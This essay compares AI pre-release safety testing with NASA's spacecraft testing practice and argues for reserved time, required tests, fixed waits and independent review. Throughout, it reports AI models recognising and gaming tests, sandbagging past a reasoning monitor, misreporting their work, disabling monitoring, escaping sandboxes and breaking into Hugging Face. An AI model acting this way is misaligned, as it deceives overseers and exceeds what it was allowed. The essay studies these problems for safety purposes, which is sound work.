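Elicitation takes skilled work, and a score can be hard to interpret without it. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI had taken from experts' answers, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. The model's real ability is somewhere between the two scores, so it could be above or below the threshold. OpenAI assumed it was above and kept strong safeguards on the model. A developer willing to do this can manage with less elicitation.

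Some tasks take a long time even with plenty of computing power. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with up to 64 helper agents working in parallel. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

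Long tasks also take a long time to build, because someone has to spend about 60 hours on a 60-hour task to measure how long it takes a person. In early 2026, METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated the human times instead of measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this is why METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For safety, it may be more useful to know which tasks a model completes 99% of the time instead of half the time, but measuring that would require many more tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that, by November 2026, METR was still finding abilities relevant to AI research increasingly hard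 to measure.

Developers can do some of the human work before they have a model to test. OpenAI based its threshold for a set of virology questions on earlier answers from 36 virologists, and it can reuse that threshold for each new model. But tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI thinks that two of the four tests it uses for this level of biological risk may no longer distinguish between strong models, and replacing them means finding new questions and new experts. AI doesn't yet seem able to design new tests itself. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

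Trials with human participants are probably the hardest part to shorten. To test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit novices, divide them into groups with and without the model, and wait for them to finish experiments that can go only as fast as cells grow. OpenAI released Astra before the evidence from such trials was complete, and said that further studies of this kind might change its conclusion about the model's biological risk.

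Expert attackers need time to learn how a company's safeguards work. Four private organizations tried to get past Astra's safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. They had worked on earlier OpenAI models, which presumably saved them some preparation, and a new group would have got less done in the same number of days.

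Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, because they can't tell from a score alone whether it is wrong. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it remembered. In a protein test, some earlier checkpoints had used the name of a setting, which included "single_true", to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI found this by analyzing transcripts and retired the test partly because of it. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly.

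A quick look at a transcript can mislead too. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming cases that an automated grader had marked as cheating and assuming the grader was wrong. A closer reading showed that Claude Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions. AI can help with the reading, but people still have to check its work. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools that investigators used to review records of the Hugging Face break-in "super, super unreliable".

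Finally, if testers find a problem, they can't test a fix until the developer has made it. SecureBio waited a week between sending its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and receiving the updated variants. A testing schedule therefore needs to include time for repairs in case the tests find a problem.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a model has one serious problem that takes an average of 30 person-days of testing to find. If every person-day is equally likely to reveal the problem, the chance of missing it after *t* person-days is exp(−*t*/30).

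| Testers | Days | Tester-days | Chance of missing the problem |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 85% |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 37% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 19% |
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 0.2% |

Ten testers can make up for much of the lost time if the model has only one problem. With three such problems, all independent, they would have a 47% chance of missing at least one.

The formula assumes that testers work independently, are equally productive every day, and recognize the problem when they see it. In practice, extra testers probably help less, because people with similar training tend to try similar things. Testers also need time to set up. If each spends the first two days on setup, ten testers have only 30 productive tester-days in a five-day window, and the chance of missing the problem rises from 19% to 37%. One tester working for 50 days would lose only two days to setup and have a 20% chance of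 missing it.

The average of 30 tester-days matters even more. If it were three tester-days, a single tester would have about an 81% chance of finding the problem in five days. The example shows that finding no serious problems in a week is weak evidence that none exist, if such problems are hard to find. Nobody knows the right average for a real model, so the example can't show that a week is too short.

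Extra testers don't help find a problem that takes longer to appear than any one test lasts. Suppose an agent begins to ignore its instructions after ten days of continuous work. A hundred testers with five days each would all miss the problem because none would reach the tenth day, even though the formula, applied to their 500 tester-days, would put the chance of missing it near zero. Testing the task in short pieces wouldn't help either, just as Boeing missed a fault that carried over from one part of Starliner's flight to the next because it tested the software in pieces.

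AI systems show signs of problems like this. AISI found preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to follow in the later steps of a long task. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in. A few days of testing with a fresh copy of the model could easily have missed this behavior, though finding it wouldn't necessarily have taken months.

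### The tested version and the released version

When outsiders test an unfinished version, as METR did with GPT-4.5, the value of their results depends on what changes late in training. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test about 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. A tester with an early checkpoint would have badly underestimated how often the finished model did this.

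OpenAI found that Astra also became better at controlling its written reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is a bad sign for safety tests because many monitoring systems read that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. On reasoning of similar length, the finished model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't yet know why.

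Late training can also make a model safer, so early tests may overstate its risks. A company can easily repeat its automated tests on the final version. A month of expert work is harder to repeat, so the company has to judge whether the old results still apply.

Even with the right checkpoint, testers may not be testing the product that people use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its apps had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the prompts that safeguards flagged. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that one of these apps recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

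### Tests that a model recognizes

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real conversations, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. On a similar benchmark from 2025, models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. The two benchmarks used different transcripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

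These figures show that models can recognize a test when asked to, and they often do so unprompted too. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of a test in 51% of samples at its highest reasoning setting and 41% at its second-highest, where GPT-5.5 had done so in 28%. The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Whether this changes their behavior is less clear. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models but that the effects on its behavior were modest. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed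 the results a lot, and giving it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. A model that recognizes a test can therefore look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

A small experiment by peralice suggests the opposite. In one environment where models had a chance to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. But peralice tested only one environment over a couple of days and called the findings very tentative.

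Developers and evaluators have sometimes decided that they couldn't use safety test results because the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of the tests. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model had recognized them as tests, according to the system card, as quoted by Willison (2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs of test awareness but hardly estimates how this changed its behavior.

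Running a test for longer doesn't help if the model recognizes the test or if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Repeating the test would have given a more precise score, but not a better measure of how well the model finds information.

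If the invented example includes a one-in-five chance that the tests can't reveal the problem at all, the chance of missing it after 180 tester-days is about 20% instead of 0.2%. More testing can't bring it below 20%.

A model might also hide its abilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, though it had caught nearly all such questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't report that Astra does this without being told to, but it concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its abilities.

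Better tests would help more than longer ones. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' real coding tasks with Astra, using simulated tools. When another model was shown the real and simulated versions together and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness of a test in about 10% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's environments. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal states so that it behaves in a test as it would with real users. One team did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to behave differently in tests. Outside testers can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Both approaches take time to develop, but most of that work can happen before a release is close.

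### Releasing first and patching later

Developers can reply that they don't need to find every problem before a release. They can start with a small group of users, monitor the results, and correct or withdraw the model, whereas a spacecraft usually gets one attempt.

This reply is strong for many problems. Early use tests a model in ways a laboratory can't match, and it reveals rare faults quickly. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 responses for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system without permission. If the same rate held elsewhere, a million tasks would produce about 630 such cases, soon giving the company plenty to study. Releasing in stages works well if the model runs only on the company's own computers, each failure causes little irreversible harm, and the company notices failures quickly.

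The early users also have to resemble the later ones. The organizations that got Astra first could find ordinary faults, but companies that use a model to defend their networks won't show how criminals would use it. Each stage has to last long enough for someone to find a problem and respond. Astra's first stage was due to last only days, which leaves little time to find problems that develop slowly. A minimum waiting period between stages would help.

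Patching doesn't work for models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Releasing such a model is much closer to launching a spacecraft, so testing it beforehand matters more. But these models are also getting better at recognizing tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a study by Neo Research of Singapore, which found that within months Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose developer offers the weights for download, scored 60% in that study, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin,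 2026).

Releasing in stages also doesn't prevent harm that happens before the first stage, while a company is training the model or using it internally. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Gioino reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring used on public versions. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, because incidents like these had made it less certain. OpenAI has since required Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely, and it begins with a period of restricted use. Wide internal use is in effect an earlier release, and the tests required for it can also be rushed.

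Some harm happens too quickly for a patch to prevent it. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use when it works for outside users and can pause a conversation when it detects something serious, although it can't do this for some requests from other companies' programs. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harmful actions can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of some data, or helps an attacker steal it, correcting the model the next day can protect other customers but doesn't undo the harm.

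## Reserved time, required tests and the choice to postpone

Developers have to finish some tests before a release, even when other work has run over, because a patch afterward can come too late. Spacecraft programs protect their testing by reserving time and money and by requiring certain tests, and they can postpone the launch if those measures aren't enough.

### Budgeting to a 70% confidence level

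Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to budget projects costing more than about $250 million so that they have a 70% chance of meeting both their budget and their launch date. This probability is called the joint confidence level. Analysts estimate it by simulation:

1. They list the remaining tasks, note which ones have to finish before others can start, and attach a cost to each.
2. They replace each single estimate with a range. They also add specific risks, such as a 20% chance that a failed vibration test costs three months.
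3. A computer picks a value from every range and works out the total cost and finishing date. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. The joint confidence level is the share of these runs that stay within both the budget and the schedule.

Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 7,800 stay within budget, 7,600 finish on time and 7,000 do both. The joint confidence level is 70%, lower than the 78% for budget alone or the 76% for schedule alone. If the joint level is too low, managers can add money, move the date or reduce what the spacecraft has to do.

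NASA usually gives the project manager less than the full amount, often enough for about a 50% chance, and keeps the rest at a higher level. This prevents the manager from spending the whole reserve on construction, but the calculation doesn't set any of it aside for testing. Rules on schedule margin reserve time for testing more directly. A common rule at NASA centers is to hold one month in reserve for each year of work before assembly and two months for each year of assembly and testing, when faults tend to appear.

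Audit findings on the policy are mixed. In the policy's first years, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported smaller overruns in NASA's large projects, but in 2018 it reported an average launch delay of 12 months, the longest in ten years of these reviews. NASA's Inspector General examined the method in 2015 and considered it useful, but warned that it couldn't fix unstable funding or account for risks that nobody had listed. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, was given a new plan in 2011 with a joint confidence level of about 66% and a launch in 2018, but it launched at the end of 2021. The three-year delay suggests that the ranges were too narrow, although one miss doesn't prove that the 66% estimate was wrong. NASA's large projects are also too few and too different for a comparison of overruns before and after 2009 to show the policy's effect.

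An AI developer that releases a model every few weeks could check its estimates much sooner. It would have to record the expected and actual length of each round of testing, and how often testers found something that needed repair. If four in ten releases needed a repair that added two weeks, a schedule without those two weeks would have at most a 60% chance of being met.

### Required tests and formal exceptions

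Managers can reserve time for testing and still decide to use it for something else. If a test is required, engineers who want to skip it have to request a waiver and explain what they are omitting. Without such a rule, a test can be missed because nobody schedules it, as seems to have happened when engineers rewired the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors and didn't repeat the test of unfolding the legs.

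After the 1999 losses, NASA's assessment team wanted senior, program and project managers all to assess and accept each risk. It also wanted contractors to formally notify their customer when they departed from accepted practice, because Lockheed Martin's senior management hadn't done so on Mars '98.

No project can follow "test as you fly" completely. Engineers can't reproduce Mars's gravity, its thin air and a full-speed descent in one test on Earth. In practice, they apply the rule by listing every difference between the test and the flight, then looking for another way to check whatever each difference might hide. For Starliner in 2019, such a list would have included the two gaps that mattered: the joint simulation ended at separation, and an emulator was used in place of the real controller.

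Starliner's later flights are some evidence that required tests help, though Boeing had changed more than its tests. The evidence that requiring waivers helps is weaker. On Deep Space 2, managers at every level knew about the deleted impact test and agreed to it. Waivers can also accumulate without review. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that the program had more than 3,000 waivers for critical parts, over a third of which had not been reviewed in ten years. Requiring a waiver protects a test only if the approver can realistically refuse, which depends largely on who the approver is.

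For an AI model, "test as you fly" would mean testing the checkpoint the company will release, with the tools and safeguards users will get, on tasks as long as the ones users will give it. Developers have good reasons for some exceptions, such as using a helpful-only version to measure dangerous abilities. System cards already mention many of these exceptions, but readers usually have to collect them from hundreds of pages. Listing them in one place, with the name of the person who accepted each one, would take a developer very little work.

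### Missions that NASA postponed

The assessment team ended its lessons with "If not ready—do not launch." It wrote that missing a launch opportunity is serious, "but not as serious as proceeding without being ready." Since then, NASA has postponed three planetary missions that had problems shortly before launch.

| Mission | Planned launch | Actual launch | Main cause | Added cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
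| Mars Science Laboratory (the Curiosity rover) | Autumn 2009 | November 2011 | Late motors for the rover's moving parts | About $400 million | Landed in 2012 and worked for more than a decade |
| InSight, a Mars lander | March 2016 | May 2018 | A leak in the vacuum container of its seismometer | About $154 million | Recorded more than 1,300 marsquakes, but its heat probe couldn't dig in |
| Psyche, an asteroid mission | August 2022 | October 2023 | Late flight software and test equipment | More than $100 million | Due to arrive in 2029 instead of 2026 |

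InSight is the clearest case for postponing. The seismometer was the lander's main instrument, and engineers knew it wouldn't be sensitive enough with a leak. Launching on time would almost certainly have wasted most of the mission. NASA didn't need much courage to postpone, because the fault was obvious. Mars Science Laboratory also lacked working parts.

Psyche's situation is closer to an AI developer's. The spacecraft was already in Florida and could physically have been launched. But the team lacked proof that the software would control it properly in space, because the software and the testbeds used to simulate the spacecraft were late. By the time the testbeds worked, there wasn't enough time left in the launch window to finish the checks. NASA gave up the window to complete tests that might have found no problems.

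Thomas Young, who had chaired the Mars assessment team in 2000, also chaired the review board that examined the delay. The board found that JPL had too few experienced people for the number of projects it was running, much as his earlier team had found. The delay also affected other missions. NASA postponed VERITAS, a mission to Venus, by at least three years, partly to free staff. The two small Janus spacecraft, which were going to share Psyche's rocket, could no longer reach their asteroids and never flew.

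Two of the three missions have succeeded and the third is still on its way, which looks much better than the record of 1999. But these missions also had far more money than Mars '98, more staff and usually more margin. Money can buy testing even when the launch date is fixed. Both Mars Exploration Rovers succeeded without a postponement after NASA let their cost grow to pay for extra shifts and test equipment. Comparing Curiosity with the Mars Polar Lander therefore cannot separate the effect of two extra years from the effect of a budget many times larger.

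Extra time doesn't guarantee that a team will resolve every problem. In early 2011, months before Mars Science Laboratory's rescheduled launch, NASA's Inspector General found that the project still had about 1,200 open problem reports.

### Minimum periods and conditions for AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the best-known rule that puts a number on testing time. Its guidance is that evaluators need 20 business days for most evaluations, though the right length depends on the risk and the method. This isn't a mandatory waiting period for every new model, so a company could allow less time for a simple test, and a difficult one may need more.

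The period given as guidance is longer than the access outside testers have described. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, SecureBio had 18 days (about 14 business days) with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. These shorter periods aren't necessarily departures from the code, since a developer's own staff may have tested for much longer.

Safety frameworks rely more on conditions than on fixed periods of time. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards at the High and Critical levels, whether the company takes a week or a year to meet that requirement. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied new assessments partly to time, but it did not set a minimum number of days for any particular test.

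A condition like this works only if someone decides that it applies. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Fortune (2026) reported afterwards that some AI safety experts thought these models might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause in development.

On August 7, OpenAI applied the condition to a different model, Astra. After internal tests, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

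The wording "cannot rule out" matters because OpenAI imposed the stricter rules without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. Unfinished tests therefore led to more caution, whereas on Mars '98 they had left risks that nobody measured. Still, the protection didn't add much calendar time. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card 27 days later, before the trials with human participants were complete.

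### OpenAI's pauses and its withdrawn model

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. It described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post.

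OpenAI used the time to isolate programs that run code written by models, and to cut many of them off from the internet. It also set up a monitoring system that is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

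The second pause began in the week before September 28, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorization. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart about a month later, on October 23, after tightening security and barring internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used the pause to attack the new boundaries with its strongest models. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

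Both pauses gave OpenAI time to make its research safer, not to evaluate an upcoming model for longer. Other releases continued. OpenAI published an update to two other models on October 7, while training of its most advanced models was still suspended.

The closest counterpart to a postponed launch is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but said on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it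 was better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was dropping the model to work on the safety of later, more capable ones. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later, whereas a Mars mission that misses its launch window waits 26 months for the next one.

This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, even close to the planned date. By contrast, employees said that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o in 2024 before testing began. But this decision was easier than NASA's on Psyche, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, the tests had found a definite fault, and customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that misreports its work. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would hold back a model only because its tests were unfinished.

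Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, some commenters asked after the August pause how anyone outside OpenAI could tell a pause for safety from a training run that had gone badly. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is harder to apply to GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI named two faults that reflected badly on its own training.

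Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such choices and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. A developer that postpones a release to repair a model therefore needs to run new tests on the repaired version as well as repeat the old tests.

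### A fixed wait before internal use

A delay before public release doesn't protect anyone from what a model does inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against its developers, or someone could steal it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and warns against delaying only the public release. By then, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. During a delay like that, a company can keep using the model to build its successor.

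On November 11, 2026, Anna Wang, writing in a personal capacity, proposed a fixed wait for this earlier stage in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). Before using a checkpoint internally, a developer would send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a set number of days afterward, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents.

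The wait would apply to models that were above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete it. A developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that research would build up during the delay and speed up progress afterward. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

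The hash makes it easy to verify which version the developer submitted and when, so the company can't quietly substitute another. But an auditor would need access to the company's records to establish that staff left the model alone during the wait.

The proposal doesn't settle when the period starts or ends. It could start with the first checkpoint, the last one, or one similar enough to the version the company will use. It could end after a set number of days or when the developer meets some condition. There is also no agreed penalty for a developer that wrongly claims its model isn't covered. "Substantially more capable" is hard to define because evaluators struggle to measure capability.

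Repairing a model during the waiting period makes it hard to decide when the wait should start. Suppose testers find a fault on the eighth day of a ten-day wait, and the developer repairs it. The repaired model has different weights and therefore a new hash. Restarting the wait gives the developer a reason to leave minor faults alone, but letting it continue allows the developer to make large changes on the last day and use a model that nobody has tested. NASA faced the same choice with the lander's wiring and later advised repeating the test unless there is a clear reason not to. An auditor could apply this advice by shortening the second wait when the change is small and the important tests have been repeated.

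At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a narrower wait, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Unlike Wang's proposal, this lets the company use the model for other internal work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that included testing, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

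Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

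Häggström considered the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous abilities, the waits would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to examine the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was slightly worse.

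These critics want to slow AI development by years, which a short wait doesn't do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks many years are necessary. But if the estimate is right and 60 days of testing for every new model would delay the industry by only four months in total, the narrower goal of protecting tests can be met with little delay. The estimate depends on a speculative model, though, and a company that waits alone could lose more than one whose competitors wait too.

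### Idle waits and weak tests

A developer could satisfy a fixed wait by doing nothing for 14 days, or by running tests that it knows the model will pass. This concern is realistic, because Starliner's launch slipped for years and the team still didn't do the long series of thruster tests that the spacecraft needed. An outsider can check the length of a wait much more easily than the quality of a test.

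But a wait removes one of the main reasons for cutting tests. If a company can't use a model for 30 days anyway, skipping a 25-day test doesn't let it start any sooner. Skipping the test still saves money and staff time, so some temptation remains. Unlike Starliner's series of short delays, a wait known in advance also lets testers plan long tests and book people for them.

The minimum risks becoming the normal length. Ten days would have been too short for SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, because the updated variants arrived 11 days after access began. Ninety days would allow time for repairs and some trials with human participants, but companies would resist it much more strongly, and it would be excessive for a small update.

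A condition such as OpenAI's requirement for sufficient safeguards addresses what matters, but the company that wants to use the model also judges whether it has met the condition. A fixed wait is crude, but the company can't claim to have met it early. Developers could combine the two by publishing a list of required tests before training ends, waiting a minimum number of days, and extending the wait if a required test is unfinished. Anyone who wanted to proceed without that test would have to request a waiver, which would show which test was being skipped to keep the schedule.

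## Testers and reviewers who do not answer to the project

A waiver or a fixed wait protects a test only if someone can judge the evidence without worrying about the release date. Reviewers shouldn't have built the system, because people who check their own work tend to repeat the assumptions behind their mistakes. They should report to someone other than the project manager, who has a date to meet. Their funding should come from outside the project, or the manager can save money by cutting the review. They also need to see the evidence for themselves and be free to publish what they find.

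A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. NASA's definition of independent verification and validation (IV&V) covers independence in staff, management and money. Access to evidence and freedom to publish are harder to get at an AI developer, where an outside reviewer usually has to negotiate for both.

### The experts who listed the right failure

The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in September 1999, ten weeks before the Mars Polar Lander was due to arrive. JPL used the time to look for anything that might destroy the lander too. It assembled more than 50 senior technical experts, who drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed landing back to its possible causes. For each cause, they reviewed what the project had done to prevent it, using design documents, the test program and interviews with the people who had built the lander and were flying it.

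Their list of causes included a touchdown sensor that triggered too early, which probably destroyed the lander. Lockheed Martin told the experts how the software worked and how its engineers had tested it. The software didn't work as described, but JPL later found that Lockheed Martin's account had left the experts with no concerns.

A second group, the Red Team, reviewed the experts' work and checked whether the project had dealt with the recommendations from the orbiter investigation. It presented its final report on November 23. The experts' final report is dated December 1, two days before the landing.

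The experts were at least partly separate from the project (they worked for JPL, which also managed it), but they had no evidence of their own on this point. To get it, someone would have had to run the flight software and give it a brief false signal from a leg. The correction was one line of code, which controllers could probably have sent to the lander by radio. This is easy to say now that everyone knows which item on the list mattered. The experts had ten weeks to review the whole landing and couldn't have retested everything.

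NASA gave later reviewers more power. For missions on expendable rockets, center directors appointed new Red Teams of experts from outside the center that managed the mission. These teams could prescribe extra tests or analysis. According to NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000), some did, and the projects always finished the extra work before launch. All of NASA's missions between the Mars losses and that report, in December 2000, met their objectives. That record is encouraging, but it covers only about a year, when everyone at NASA had reason to be careful.

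### Software analysis in West Virginia

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) program has been based in Fairmont, West Virginia, since 1993. The agency set it up after the National Research Council and the investigators of the 1986 Challenger accident called for more independent checks on the space shuttle. The program's core budget, around $40 million a year, comes from NASA's safety organization, not from the projects it examines.

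The program's analysts review a project's software requirements, design, code and tests, and can run the software in their own simulators. They ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it shouldn't, and respond properly when something goes wrong. The second question needs asking separately because code can meet its written requirements and still do something it shouldn't, as the Polar Lander's did when its touchdown error stopped the engines in the air.

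The program concentrates on the riskiest software in NASA's most critical missions. It reports faults to the project, which can correct them or accept the risk. Serious disagreements can go to senior safety officials before launch, but the program has no veto.

Studies of independent checking have found benefits, but the evidence is fairly thin. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley center and Virginia Tech compared software development with and without independent checkers and found that the checkers helped catch faults earlier, though the experiment was far smaller than a planetary mission. Other studies have estimated the financial return of NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) program from what each fault would have cost to fix later. Those estimates depend heavily on assumptions about when the developer would have found the fault anyway. Comparing the success rates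 of missions with and without IV&V wouldn't settle the question either, because NASA assigns IV&V to its most critical software.

### Technical authority after Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch and made a hole. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

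Schedule pressure was part of this. NASA had committed to finishing the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank came off and hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers didn't classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have brought closer scrutiny before the next launch. NASA flew two more shuttles before the study of the cause was complete, and the second was Columbia. The board thought NASA had gradually accepted more risk to stay on schedule.

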